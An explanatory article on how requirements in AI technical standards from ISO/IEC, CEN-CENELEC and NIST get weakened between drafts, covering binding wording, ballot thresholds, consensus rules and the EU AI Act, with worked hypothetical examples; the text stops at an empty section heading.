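# What gets cut between draft and final AI technical standards, and why

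## What AI standards are and how a draft can be weakened

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out, by consensus, rules or characteristics for a product, process or service. Consensus here means general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, with no sustained opposition on substantial issues. Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) turn broad aims such as "manage the risk" into statements that a company can follow and an auditor can check, such as who tests a system, how often, against what limit, and how long records are kept. They are private rules, as Ho-Dac (2023) points out in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, and nobody has to follow them unless a law or contract makes them compulsory.

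A committee usually spends years on a standard and produces several drafts. Between the first and the last, it may replace a numerical limit with a general duty, turn a requirement into advice, or delete a whole clause. Some of these changes reduce what a company must do, while others only tidy the text. The two kinds can look similar, so telling them apart requires a method.

### Who writes AI standards

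The international committee is SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members, called national bodies, are standards organisations that represent their countries and vote and comment on drafts. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey et al., 2025) dates the start of SC 42's work on AI standards to 2018. The committee has since produced documents on risk management (ISO/IEC 23894), robustness (ISO/IEC 24029-2) and how an organisation should manage its AI work as a whole (ISO/IEC 42001).

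Its European counterpart is JTC 21. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set it up in June 2021, and experts join it through their national bodies. JTC 21 can adopt an ISO/IEC text outright, but it writes its own where the international text does not fit European law, as happened with ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission found that this standard uses a different idea of "risk" from the EU's AI Act and has a different overall objective.

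The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance on AI, which companies may use, adapt or ignore, rather than consensus standards. NIST is an agency of the Department of Commerce, and its staff draft a text, invite comments and decide on the final wording themselves. National bodies do not vote on the text, and NIST can publish it without settling sustained objections. NIST also answers to the executive branch, which can tell it to revise a document.

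### Which words bind

Standards writers use a few verbs in fixed senses. "Shall" marks a requirement, which a company must meet to claim that it conforms to the standard. "Should" marks a recommendation, which the company can decline to follow and still claim to conform. "May" gives permission, and "can" states a possibility. A statement of any of these kinds is called a "provision."

Where a provision appears in a standard matters as much as its verb. Users of the standard must follow its normative text, while informative text, including notes and examples, only explains. An annex can be either, and its heading shows which. A test method written with "shall" in a normative clause therefore binds everyone who claims conformity, but it stops being binding if it is moved to an informative annex, even if the wording stays the same.

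NIST's guidance recommends outcomes and actions but contains no requirements in this sense, so a "shall" cannot become a "should" there. A NIST draft is weakened when one of these recommendations is removed, loses detail or covers fewer cases.

### What the AI Act adds

A cut to most standards affects only the companies that choose to use them. Cuts matter more under the AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024. The Act's heaviest duties concern high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives as examples software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates credit, and AI safety components in products such as surgical robots. The provider, meaning whoever develops such a system or has it developed and brings it to market under their own name, must manage its risks, govern its data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and run a quality management system, among other things. The Act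 states these duties in general terms, following a European pattern that dates from 1985, in which the law sets "essential requirements" and standards fill in the technical detail.

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support such a law. CEN and CENELEC finish the text, and the Commission then assesses it against the law and its own request. If satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Anyone who follows the standard from then on has a presumption of conformity, which means the law assumes they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards explains that this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who must disprove conformity. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that the standard has no legal effect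 until the reference is published.

Annex ZA, a table at the back of the standard, shows which articles of the law its clauses cover. If a committee drops a requirement on testing, the provider's duty under the Act does not change, because a standard cannot amend a law. But if Annex ZA no longer lists the article behind that requirement, the presumption shrinks, and the provider has to prove compliance on that point by other means. If the article is still listed, the provider gets the same presumption for less work. The Commission can prevent that by refusing to cite the standard. Member states and the European Parliament can also object after citation, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

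The high-risk rules were originally due to apply in two steps, in August 2026 and August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both:

- from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, education and credit;
- from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product legislation already covers.

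The rules cover a high-risk system already on the market before its compliance date only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

Late standards were one of the official reasons for the delay. CEN and CENELEC missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). When the briefing was updated on 21 October 2026, one harmonised standard for the Act was in place, EN 18286:2026 on quality management systems, and the rest were still in development. EN 18286 was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots.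 It points providers of these models to a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

### Changes that weaken a provision

Eight kinds of change reduce what a text demands.

| Change | What happens to the provision | What a company can now do |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The duty disappears and no other clause carries it | Stop doing it and still claim conformity |
| "Shall" becomes "should" | A requirement turns into a recommendation | Decline it |
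| Move to an informative annex | The wording survives where it only explains | Treat it as an example |
| Result replaced by a procedure | A demanded outcome turns into a duty to define, assess or document | Accept a poor outcome, if the paperwork is in order |
| Specific method or number replaced by a general duty | A named test or threshold turns into "adequate" or "appropriate" | Choose its own test or threshold |
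| Narrower scope | The same duty covers fewer systems, people or stages of use | Leave the rest out |
| Lower type of document | The provision goes into a technical specification or technical report | Follow the standard without it |
| Postponement | The committee holds the provision over for a later edition | Wait |

A technical specification can contain requirements but has a lower status than a full standard, while a technical report only provides information. A typical example is CEN-CENELEC's draft technical report *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, whose abstract says it contains no requirements or guidance and gives no presumption of conformity. Lewis and colleagues observe that ethics and fundamental rights appear in AI standardisation only in non-normative technical reports. They link this to drafting rules that keep legal compliance out of standards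 and to doubts about the committees' democratic legitimacy. This placement would count as a weakening only if an earlier draft had put the same provisions in a full standard.

The Digital Omnibus is a law, not a standard, but its edits are public and come with official reasons, which makes it a convenient source of real examples. Article 4 of the AI Act used to oblige companies to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The new article obliges them to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" and adds that they need not guarantee any specific level. Both versions use "shall", so a search for deleted "shalls" would miss the change from requiring a result to requiring an effort. The European Parliament and Council explain the change by the burden on companies, particularly smaller ones. Any suspicion that lobbying lay behind it is a guess until another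 source supports it, and should be recorded separately from the documented reason.

The same regulation also moved a template to a lower type of document. The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding act setting out a template for providers' plans to monitor their systems after sale. It must now publish guidance with a voluntary template instead, by 2 September 2027. The stated reason is flexibility for providers.

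Two of the eight classes have some support in the European Commission's own practice. The Commission reviews harmonised standards using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests should be reproducible and show compliance objectively, and requirements should cover the product's design and properties rather than the company's competence or resources. Replacing a threshold with "adequate", or an outcome with a procedure, moves a text away from those criteria.

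Such changes are not always mistakes. A committee may drop a number because nobody can defend it for every use. A 5% error rate, for example, could be too lax for a medical device and needlessly strict for a film recommender. Some subjects are also procedural. Article 17 of the Act requires a quality management system, so a standard on that article will mostly describe what an organisation does. Here, "weakened" means only that a text binds its users less, whether or not the committee was right to change it.

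### Changes that are not losses

Committees also strengthen provisions and add new ones. When they merge two requirements into one sentence, remove a duplicate or move a provision to a better place, a comparison of the two drafts shows the change as missing text.

The Omnibus deletes paragraph 5 of Article 10, which let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, subject to six safeguards. It moves all six to a new Article 4a, so anyone comparing only Article 10 would wrongly report them as lost. Article 4a also extends the permission to other providers and to deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. This wider permission is an addition but not a stronger requirement, and a privacy advocate may well dislike it.

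Moving a provision to another document is neutral only if the provision actually appears there. The Omnibus also moves the EU's machinery regulation from one list in the Act's annexes to another. This seemingly administrative change means that most of the Act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery, and the Commission has to write matching requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until those requirements exist, the change should be described as a narrowing of scope with a promised replacement. Similarly, a provision left out of a standard counts as postponed only if the committee has recorded a plan for it in the next edition; otherwise it counts as deleted.

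### One clause in three versions

The clause below comes from an imaginary standard for recruitment software and covers testing before release. The first draft has ten requirements.

| No. | First draft | Second draft | Final text | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider shall test the system before each release | Unchanged | Shall test before each release and once a year afterwards | Strengthening |
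| 2 | Shall use at least 1,000 test cases | Shall use an adequate number of test cases | As in second draft | Number replaced by a general duty |
| 3 | The error rate shall not exceed 5% for any group of applicants | Unchanged | The provider shall set and document an acceptable error rate for each group | Result replaced by a procedure |
| 4 | People who did not build the system shall run the tests | Unchanged | People who did not build the system should run the tests | "Shall" becomes "should" |
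| 5 | The provider shall keep test records for ten years | One sentence with no. 6 | As in second draft | Merging |
| 6 | Shall keep test records in a form that auditors can read | One sentence with no. 5 | As in second draft | Merging |
| 7 | Shall record the result of each test | Absent; clause 9 already requires it | As in second draft | Removal of a duplicate |
| 8 | Shall inform deployers of known failures | In clause 12, same wording | As in second draft | Relocation |
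| 9 | Shall publish a summary of the results | Unchanged | Absent | Deletion |
| 10 | Shall test for foreseeable misuse | Unchanged | An example in an informative annex | Move to an informative annex |
| 11 | None | Shall repeat the tests after retraining | As in second draft | Addition |

Duties are counted individually, and each has one party, one action and one object. A sentence with two duties counts as two, so merging sentences doesn't change the total. A duty from the earlier version counts as deleted only if it can't be found anywhere in the later document or in any companion standard that document refers to. Each duty gets one label. If two labels fit, the duty gets the one that represents the greater loss, and a note records the other.

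Retained, weakened and deleted duties are each measured as a share of the requirements in the earlier version. A duty counts as retained if it binds at least as strongly as before, so this category includes strengthened duties. Added duties are measured as a share of the requirements in the later version, because they did not exist in the earlier one.

Of the ten requirements in the first draft, the final text keeps five at full strength (nos. 1, 5, 6, 7 and 8), weakens four (nos. 2, 3, 4 and 10) and deletes one (no. 9). Two of the weakened ones (nos. 4 and 10) are no longer binding, so they don't count as requirements in the final text. That leaves seven of the original ten. The new requirement brings the total to eight, so the added share is one in eight.

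| Comparison | Requirements at the start | Retained | Weakened | Deleted | Added, as a share of the later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to second draft | 10 | 9 (90%) | 1 (10%) | 0 | 1 of 11 (9%) |
| Second draft to final text | 11 | 7 (64%) | 3 (27%) | 1 (9%) | 0 of 8 |
| First draft to final text | 10 | 5 (50%) | 4 (40%) | 1 (10%) | 1 of 8 (12.5%) |

Counting deleted sentences would miss what the clause lost between its first two drafts. Three sentences are missing from the second draft, but none is a loss, because one was merged with another, one was a duplicate and one stated a duty that now appears elsewhere. The only real loss at this stage is the minimum of 1,000 test cases, which disappeared when a few words changed in a sentence that is still in place.

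Over the whole history, the raw count gives five missing sentences (nos. 6 to 10, if no. 5 stands for the merged pair). The traced count also gives five, in this case duties that were weakened or removed. The totals match by coincidence, since only nos. 9 and 10 are on both lists. The raw count wrongly counts three sentences as missing duties and leaves out the test cases, the error limit and the independent testers, which are arguably the most important parts of the clause.

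Percentages give every duty the same weight, so the 5% error limit, which protects applicants directly, counts as much as the readable file format, which is a convenience for auditors. A committee could keep 90% of its requirements and still cut the most important one, so the percentages are of little use without the list of duties they are based on.

Careful readers will classify some wordings differently. "Shall consider independent testing" keeps the word "shall", but a provider can conform by considering testing and rejecting it, so the wording best fits the category of a result replaced by a procedure. "Where appropriate" is harder to classify. It narrows the scope if the standard specifies who decides what is appropriate and by what test, but comes closer to turning the whole requirement into a recommendation if the decision is left to the provider.

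### What outsiders can see

All this assumes that the earlier versions are available, and for NIST they largely are. The agency posts its public drafts online and has published comments it received on them, so anyone can compare a change with the comments that asked for it. Unless NIST explains the change, a match only suggests why it was made, because several people may have asked for the same thing and the staff may have had their own reasons.

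The other bodies are much more closed. ISO forbids participants to share working documents or minutes outside the committee or to distribute draft content at any stage, though they may share the committee's resolutions. CEN and CENELEC also keep working documents among the bodies taking part, a policy that is now in dispute. Their code of conduct bars participants from revealing who said what without consent. As a result, outsiders who can see a change often can't tell who proposed it or why.

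The European process opens to the public once, at the Enquiry, when a draft goes out for public comment and a national vote. For instance, the Greek standards body has posted CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the October 2025 draft of the quality management standard, on its website. Outsiders can compare it line by line with the published EN 18286:2026.

The public can see little of what came before such a draft. In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the draft harmonised standards for the AI Act, and about a dozen officials commented on them. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the main problems concerned the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fit together, and their structure and scope. Changes in any of these can strengthen or weaken a provision, and the officials commented months before the public could read the quality management draft.

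The invented clause shows how this affects the figures. If only the second draft and the final text were public, a reader would find 27% of the requirements weakened, rather than the 40% found using the full history. "An adequate number of test cases" would look like the committee's original wording, because neither document mentions the earlier minimum of 1,000. The duty to repeat tests after retraining, a late addition, would also look original.

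Participants' recollections and interest groups' position papers can fill some of these gaps, but they come from people with a stake in the outcome and seldom quote the text that was cut. When a published standard lacks an expected safeguard, the public documents cannot show whether the committee cut it before the first public draft or nobody ever proposed it.

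## How ballots and comments change a draft

At both ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC, experts in a working group write a standard, national bodies comment and vote on it, the experts revise it, and the national bodies vote again. A requirement can weaken during the first drafting or when the experts revise the text after comments. Once the last ballot opens, national bodies can only accept or reject the whole document.

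### From working draft to international standard

SC 42 works under the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*, which ISO/IEC (2026) reissued as a single rulebook for both organisations. In a May letter, ISO (2026) required committees to use the new edition from 5 October 2026. SC 42 wrote most of its published standards under earlier editions, but ISO's list of the twenty main changes does not include the voting thresholds.

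A new project needs the support of two-thirds of the P-members that vote. P-members are the national bodies that take an active part in the committee, and at least four or five of those in favour, depending on the committee's size, must also supply experts. The text then goes through five stages:

1. Working draft. A project leader and the experts write the text until they reach consensus among themselves.
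2. Committee draft. The committee's members have 8 to 16 weeks to comment. This is the main stage for settling the technical content, and the committee may circulate several drafts.
3. Draft International Standard (DIS). All national bodies have 12 weeks to vote and comment.
4. Final Draft International Standard (FDIS). All national bodies have six weeks to vote on the revised text.
5. Publication. The central office corrects remaining errors and publishes the standard within six weeks.

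The chair can skip the committee draft if the experts already agree. This saves months, but national bodies then get their first formal chance to comment at the DIS stage, when the text is nearly finished.

A draft that passes the DIS ballot goes straight to publication if the committee makes no technical changes in response to comments. If the committee does make technical changes, the revised text becomes an FDIS or goes through another eight-week DIS ballot. National bodies may comment on an FDIS, but the committee can no longer act on technical comments and files them as "noted for future consideration". So if a working group softens a requirement after the DIS ballot and moves to an FDIS, a country that wants the old wording back has to vote against the entire standard.

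Under the new rules, ISO automatically cancels a project that does not reach approval within 36 months, though this deadline can be extended once by up to 12 months. A committee that cannot settle its technical disagreements in time may publish a technical specification instead.

### From working draft to European standard

JTC 21 follows CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026). The Enquiry begins when the committee's chair finds that it has reached consensus on a draft. National bodies then have 12 weeks to collect public comments and vote, or 16 if one of them asks for an extension in advance. Anyone in a member country can comment through the national standards body without belonging to it, though some countries close their consultations before the European deadline.

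The committee must then decide what to do about each comment. It can give the work to a working group but has to approve the results itself. If the vote was positive and the committee has accepted no technical changes, it may skip the Formal Vote and publish. Otherwise it prepares a final text, and the members have eight weeks to vote on it.

After a negative result at the Enquiry, the committee can revise the text and put it to the Formal Vote, or hold a second Enquiry. If the second Enquiry also shows no consensus, the committee has to consider abandoning the project or publishing the text as another type of document.

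After the Formal Vote, editors may correct only obvious editorial errors and mistakes made in preparing the final draft. In exceptional cases, the Technical Board, which oversees the standards programme, can approve limited technical changes to prevent a deficient standard. All other comments are held for the next review.

### How many votes a text needs

Each organisation applies two tests to a full standard, and a text must pass both.

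| Ballot | Votes in favour | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, DIS and FDIS | At least two-thirds of P-member votes | No more than one-quarter of all votes are negative |
| CEN, Enquiry and Formal Vote | At least 55% of members voting | The countries in favour have at least 65% of the population of all countries voting |
| CENELEC, Enquiry and Formal Vote | More than half of members voting | At least 71% of the weighted votes are in favour |

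Abstentions do not count in any of these ballots. ISO/IEC also ignore a negative vote that comes without technical comments.

Suppose 30 P-members and four other national bodies vote on a DIS. Twenty-one P-members and all four other bodies vote in favour, and nine P-members vote against. The draft passes the first test with 70% of P-member votes. But the nine negative votes are 26.5% of the 34 cast, so the draft fails even though 25 bodies support it. If one of the nine abstained, the negative share would fall to eight out of 33, or 24.2%, and the draft would pass.

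The same nine votes could not block a technical specification, which needs only two-thirds of the P-member votes. The committee can therefore keep the disputed requirement and publish a technical specification, which has lower status, or soften the requirement to win over one opponent and publish a full standard. Both count as weakening under the classification used here.

The European count is more complicated. It follows the rules of CEN or CENELEC, depending on which of them leads the work item. JTC 21's work programme records the lead, and the committee can transfer an item to the other organisation by a simple majority if the item's content belongs there. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy*, votes on a standard that the Commission has requested are also counted twice at each ballot, once for all 34 members and once for only the 29 "Blue-type" members, the national bodies of the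 EU countries, Norway and Iceland.

In a hypothetical ballot, Germany, France and Austria vote against a requested AI standard and everyone else votes in favour. The populations and weights are the ones that CEN and CENELEC use in 2026.

| Count of the 29 Blue-type members | In favour | Needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEN, members | 26 of 29 (89.7%) | 55% | Pass |
| CEN, population | 295.0 of 456.2 million (64.7%) | 65% | Fail |
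| CENELEC, members | 26 of 29 (89.7%) | More than half | Pass |
| CENELEC, weighted votes | 265 of 333 (79.6%) | 71% | Pass |

If CEN leads, three countries can stop a text that 26 support. The text would pass the count of all 34 members, where the countries in favour have 74.3% of the population. CEN's Technical Board would then have to discuss the conflicting results. If it found no consensus, the Blue-type members would take another weighted vote, which the same three countries could block again. If CENELEC leads, the standard passes unless Italy joins the opponents, which would bring support down to 70.9%.

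Austria's vote decides the outcome under CEN's rules. If it abstained, support would rise to 66.0% and the text would pass, so the committee has a strong reason to find out what Austria wants, which might be a softer or a stricter requirement.

### One comment and its decision

National bodies submit comments on a form, with one row for each comment. The example below returns to the imaginary standard for recruitment software, whose second draft contained the requirement that the error rate "shall not exceed 5% for any group of applicants". Suppose this draft is now a DIS, and Country A votes against it.

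| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| National body | Country A |
| Clause | 7.2, error rates |
| Type of comment | Technical |
| Comment | The 5% limit is unworkable for small groups, where a single error can exceed it |
| Proposed change | Delete the requirement |
| Decision | Accepted in part. The provider shall set and document an acceptable error rate for each group |

Country A marks the comment as technical because an editorial comment, such as one about spelling or layout, would not be enough to make its negative vote count. Its objection is also fair, because one error in a group of 15 applicants already gives a rate of 6.7%.

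Country B, which voted in favour, proposes instead to keep the 5% limit for groups of at least 200 applicants and add a separate test for smaller ones. Someone would have to justify the figure of 200, design the other test and defend both against new objections. The working group rejects Country B's comment and decides to let each provider set its own limit.

The secretariat must complete a report for all national bodies within 12 weeks of the end of the ballot. The report contains the result, the chair's decision on how to proceed, every comment and the secretariat's observations on each. If two P-members object to the chair's decision within eight weeks, the committee has to discuss the draft at a meeting. In this case nobody objects, so the new wording goes into the FDIS. Country B can accept it or vote against the whole standard. It may not vote in favour on condition that the limit returns.

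The change weakened the requirement more than "accepted in part" suggests. The working group kept the requirement, which Country A wanted to delete, but removed its limit, so a provider can now document an error rate of 15% and still conform. Counting accepted and rejected comments is therefore a poor way to find out whether a text became weaker. That requires comparing the proposed changes with the final wording.

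Real committees handle far more comments than this. In late 2025, the JTC 21 working group on risk management was reviewing more than 400 "reconsideration requests" on its draft, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. At its November meeting, JTC 21 also presented a calendar with strict deadlines for resolving comments. A working group with that many requests and strict deadlines has little time to design an alternative like Country B's.

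### When opposition is "sustained"

Before a draft reaches a ballot, the committee needs consensus, which the Directives define as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues". Opposition counts only if it comes from an "important part of the concerned interests". The definition also requires "seeking to take into account the views of all parties concerned" and reconciling conflicting arguments.

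The committee's chair judges whether consensus exists, after consulting the committee manager and, if necessary, the project leader. An editor may help with drafting but has no formal role in this judgement.

Suppose Country B had tried to save the 5% limit earlier, at the committee draft stage. A written comment would entitle it to a response but would not count as sustained opposition. Sustained opposition requires Country B to state its objection at a minuted meeting and maintain it, and the objection must be incompatible with what the rest of the committee has agreed.

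The Directives then leave the chair and the other committee leaders to decide, case by case, whether Country B represents an important part of the interests concerned. They might dismiss an objection from one delegation but take it seriously if consumer groups and several countries share it. If they decide the opposition is not sustained, they record it and carry on.

If a committee's leaders decide that an objection is sustained, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they don't have to succeed. ISO/IEC state that sustained opposition is not a veto. The leaders can register the objection and continue if resolving it would damage agreement on the rest of the document. The objecting country can appeal. If the chair is unsure whether there is consensus on a revised committee draft, a two-thirds majority of the participating members (P-members) who vote can be enough to move it to the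 Draft International Standard (DIS) stage.

In JTC 21, too, the chair assesses consensus and has no vote. If consensus is in doubt, a majority of the members can decide, and the committee must record any sustained opposition.

These rules give a chair a good deal of discretion. Two chairs could reasonably treat the same objection differently, and outsiders cannot normally check the decision because committee minutes are confidential. This discretion ends once a ballot opens, because the DIS and FDIS ballots depend only on the thresholds, and sustained opposition has no role.

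### Does consensus weaken requirements?

Consensus is often criticised for producing weak texts, because softening a clause is often easier than defending it. The recruitment example shows how this could happen. Supporters of the 5% limit have to produce evidence, answer objections and risk losing the ballot. Replacing the limit with "an acceptable error rate" satisfies the objectors at once. Most supporters will probably still vote in favour, because they prefer a standard with one weak clause to no standard.

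The voting rules limit this effect because a committee does not need to satisfy every objector. In the ISO/IEC ballot above, supporters could have outvoted eight opponents and kept the wording. The pressure to soften a clause is greatest when opponents are close to a blocking minority, or when the chair fears they might be.

Research supports part of the complaint. The economist Timothy Simcoe studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards by consensus. Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) linked a slowdown in its work between 1993 and 2003 to conflicts of interest that grew as the internet became commercial. This is evidence that consensus takes longer when participants have more money at stake, but the study was about delay, so it doesn't show that the resulting standards were weaker. Companies also have a stronger reason to agree on internet standards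 than on safety standards, because they need their products to be compatible.

It is also unclear how far commercial conflict explains the delays in JTC 21. *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by the committee's secretariat that the Council of the EU circulated, listed other causes: the standards were complex and the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many experts were new to drafting. The Commission mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise. These are the documented explanations, but they are not neutral, because both institutions were defending their own part in a late project.

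There is one documented case of JTC 21 setting material aside to save time. Contributors to the risk management standard had prepared material for a catalogue of risks. According to ETUC, the working group put it aside to finish the standard sooner and planned a separate project for it in 2026. Under the classification used here, this is a postponement. Nothing in ETUC's report suggests that opponents forced the catalogue out.

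Comments can also make a draft stricter. A country that finds a draft too weak can vote against it and make the same threat as one that finds it too strict. In European standardisation, the European Commission adds further pressure because it can refuse to cite a finished standard. It told the Ombudsman that its officials attend JTC 21 as observers and cannot vote.

In late 2025 the Commission reviewed JTC 21's cybersecurity draft and listed the improvements needed before it could give a presumption of conformity. The drafting team responded with a comprehensive rewrite. This is the clearest public example of comments calling for more from a JTC 21 text. But the Commission's list and the two versions are not public, so it is impossible to tell which requirements became stricter and which only clearer.

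The complaint is therefore plausible but unproven. A committee risks little by softening a clause unless someone can later reject the result. A harmonised standard needs the European Commission's acceptance as well as the national bodies' approval, and vague wording can keep it from being cited in the EU's Official Journal. An ordinary ISO/IEC standard faces no such check, so its contested requirements are probably softened more often. Testing this would require comparing many drafts from both systems.

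### The October 2025 measures

In autumn 2025, CEN and CENELEC changed the usual procedure for the delayed AI standards. On 30 September, their Technical Boards stopped registering new JTC 21 projects that had no direct link to the Commission's request. The pause was to last until the committee had held the Enquiries on the requested standards and resolved the comments. At a joint meeting on 14–16 October, the Boards agreed on further measures, aiming to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

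CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* and the November issue of the newsletter from ETUC describe the new measures:

- JTC 21 was to form a small drafting group of experts who were already active in the committee. The group would finish six of the most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments".
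- If the Enquiry vote on a draft was positive, JTC 21 could publish it without a Formal Vote.
- If it did so, it would deal with the comments from the Enquiry in the next version of the standard. Work on that version would begin immediately after publication.

Leaders of several of the standards projects wrote to CEN and CENELEC asking them to restore the consensus process, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). They argued that handing the drafts to selected experts broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, reports that drafters also warned that the faster process was likely to seriously harm standardisation. It says the drafts in question dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias.

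CEN and CENELEC replied the same day, 23 October. They called the decision "exceptional" and said it was meant to ensure timely delivery, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). Their own statement added that the measure was temporary, that the working groups would still see each draft, and that the Enquiry would remain open to everyone. They had also consulted institutional partners and the organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and other interests in European standardisation. The Commission backed the measures at JTC 21's November meeting. The committee's chair drew up an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account.

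The two sides were partly arguing about different stages. CEN and CENELEC pointed to the Enquiry, which stayed open, while the project leaders were concerned about the drafting that comes before it. A working group ordinarily develops the text and negotiates its wording, but under the new procedure it receives a finished draft and comments on it. This gives experts much less influence over whether a particular requirement is kept, and the public cannot see what the drafting group took out.

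The October decision also goes further than the existing rule for skipping the Formal Vote. The Internal Regulations let a committee skip the vote only after a positive Enquiry at which it has accepted no technical changes. The committee is supposed to consider the comments before deciding whether it needs another vote, but the October decision lets it publish first and deal with the comments later. The condition becomes almost meaningless if a committee can meet it by postponing all comments, as CEN and CENELEC could argue.

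If comments are postponed until after publication, opponents of a strict test in the Enquiry draft cannot use them to weaken it in the first edition. Nor can supporters of an important safeguard add it if the draft lacks one, and companies may rely on the incomplete standard until the next version is ready, provided the Commission cites it. National bodies would also have more reason to vote against a draft, because a comment attached to a positive vote could no longer change the first edition.

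The Commission partly made up for the lost stage. It announced in November that it would assess all the requested standards before their Enquiries, to check whether they were suitable for citation. These assessments could reveal missing requirements while the text could still be changed.

By late October 2026, only the quality management standard was in place, so the measures had not met their main aim. That standard provides little evidence about the drafting group, because its working group had agreed unanimously on the Enquiry draft on 14 October 2025, the day the Boards' meeting began.

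### Comments without a vote at NIST

Because NIST takes comments but holds no ballot, its staff can keep a recommendation that many companies oppose or remove one that nearly everyone supports. Under this process, Country A in the recruitment example would have lost the negative vote, its main source of influence. It would have had to persuade the staff that the 5% limit was wrong, while Country B would have had to persuade them to keep it.

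NIST does not put its drafts to a ballot, so it has no blocking minority to win over and one less reason to soften a text. But the lack of a ballot also removes a protection against late changes. An ISO/IEC committee that changes a technical requirement after a DIS ballot has to put the revised text to another vote, while NIST's staff can change a recommendation after the last public draft and publish it without approval from anyone outside the government.

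## Drafting rules and the ISO/IEC management standard

Words can drop out of a draft even when no country objects to them, because Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives restricts what a standard may contain and how it may be worded. ISO and IEC issued the ninth edition of Part 2 in May 2021 (ISO/IEC, 2021), while SC 42 was writing ISO/IEC 42001, its standard on AI management systems. CEN and CENELEC apply very similar rules to European standards.

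### What a standard may contain

Part 2 allows committees to include only requirements that can be objectively verified. It rules out phrases such as "sufficiently strong" because they are subjective. A committee also may not demand a certain reliability or lifetime if no known test can confirm it in a reasonably short time.

Whenever possible, a committee should also specify performance rather than design. A standard for fire doors, for example, would state how long a door must resist fire and leave the material to the manufacturer. This gives companies room to find better solutions, though Part 2 warns that a committee can leave out important features when it describes only the result.

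Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives fixes the meanings of "shall", "should", "may" and "can", and reserves "must" for constraints from outside the standard, such as a law. An editor who finds "the provider must test the system" therefore has to find out whether the committee meant "shall" or "should" and change the word. Part 2 also bars requirements from the introduction, the scope, and the notes and examples in the text.

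A standard cannot require anyone to obey the law. Guidance for ISO standards writers on the website of ANSI, the American standards body that runs SC 42's secretariat, explains that everyone must follow the law anyway, while standards are voluntary. A standard may mention a law only for information. Lewis and colleagues linked this kind of rule to the absence of fundamental rights from full AI standards.

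### Three safety clauses under the rules

Suppose a national body proposes three clauses for the imaginary standard on recruitment software, and each breaks a rule. What can replace each clause depends largely on whether the committee has a test its members accept.

| Proposed clause | What has to go | Replacement if there is an agreed test | Replacement if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider must comply with anti-discrimination law | The whole duty | A note that such law can apply | The same note |
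| The system shall be adequately robust against manipulated CVs | "Adequately robust" | The system shall detect at least 95% of the manipulated CVs in the test | The provider shall set robustness criteria and test the system against them |
| The system shall compare the rankings of three separately trained models | The prescribed design | The system shall wrongly reject no more than 2% of qualified applicants in the test | The provider shall choose and document a method for finding unreliable rankings |

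Without the legal clause, an auditor can no longer refuse a certificate on the ground that the provider broke the law. The provider still has to obey the law, so its position in court is unchanged. ISO/IEC 42001 partly works around the loss by requiring an organisation to determine which requirements of interested parties are relevant, and to include in its AI policy a commitment to meet "applicable requirements". An auditor can check both.

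The robustness clause becomes stricter than the original if there is an agreed test; otherwise it becomes a duty to follow a procedure, which auditors can verify from records. In the second case, the draft loses an ambition more than a working requirement, because "adequately robust" never gave auditors much to enforce. The clause on three models loses more, because anyone could have checked whether the provider had built them. Part 2 asks for performance requirements only where possible, so the committee could defend keeping the design requirement if nobody knew how to measure the result.

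For AI, the last column is often the realistic option. Mock, Schmitz and colleagues (2021), in *Management System Support for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, described research on how to measure properties such as fairness and robustness as still under way. The rules call for verifiable results, and when nobody can verify a result, a procedure is the easiest requirement to write. This benefits companies that dislike strict limits, even if they never submit a comment.

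Committees don't always apply the rules consistently. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to select "appropriate" ways of treating risks and to make their AI policy available to interested parties "as appropriate", although the word is about as subjective as "adequate". A note to one of its definitions also says that all identified risks "shall" be documented, which is an unusual place for a requirement.

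### A template with fixed text

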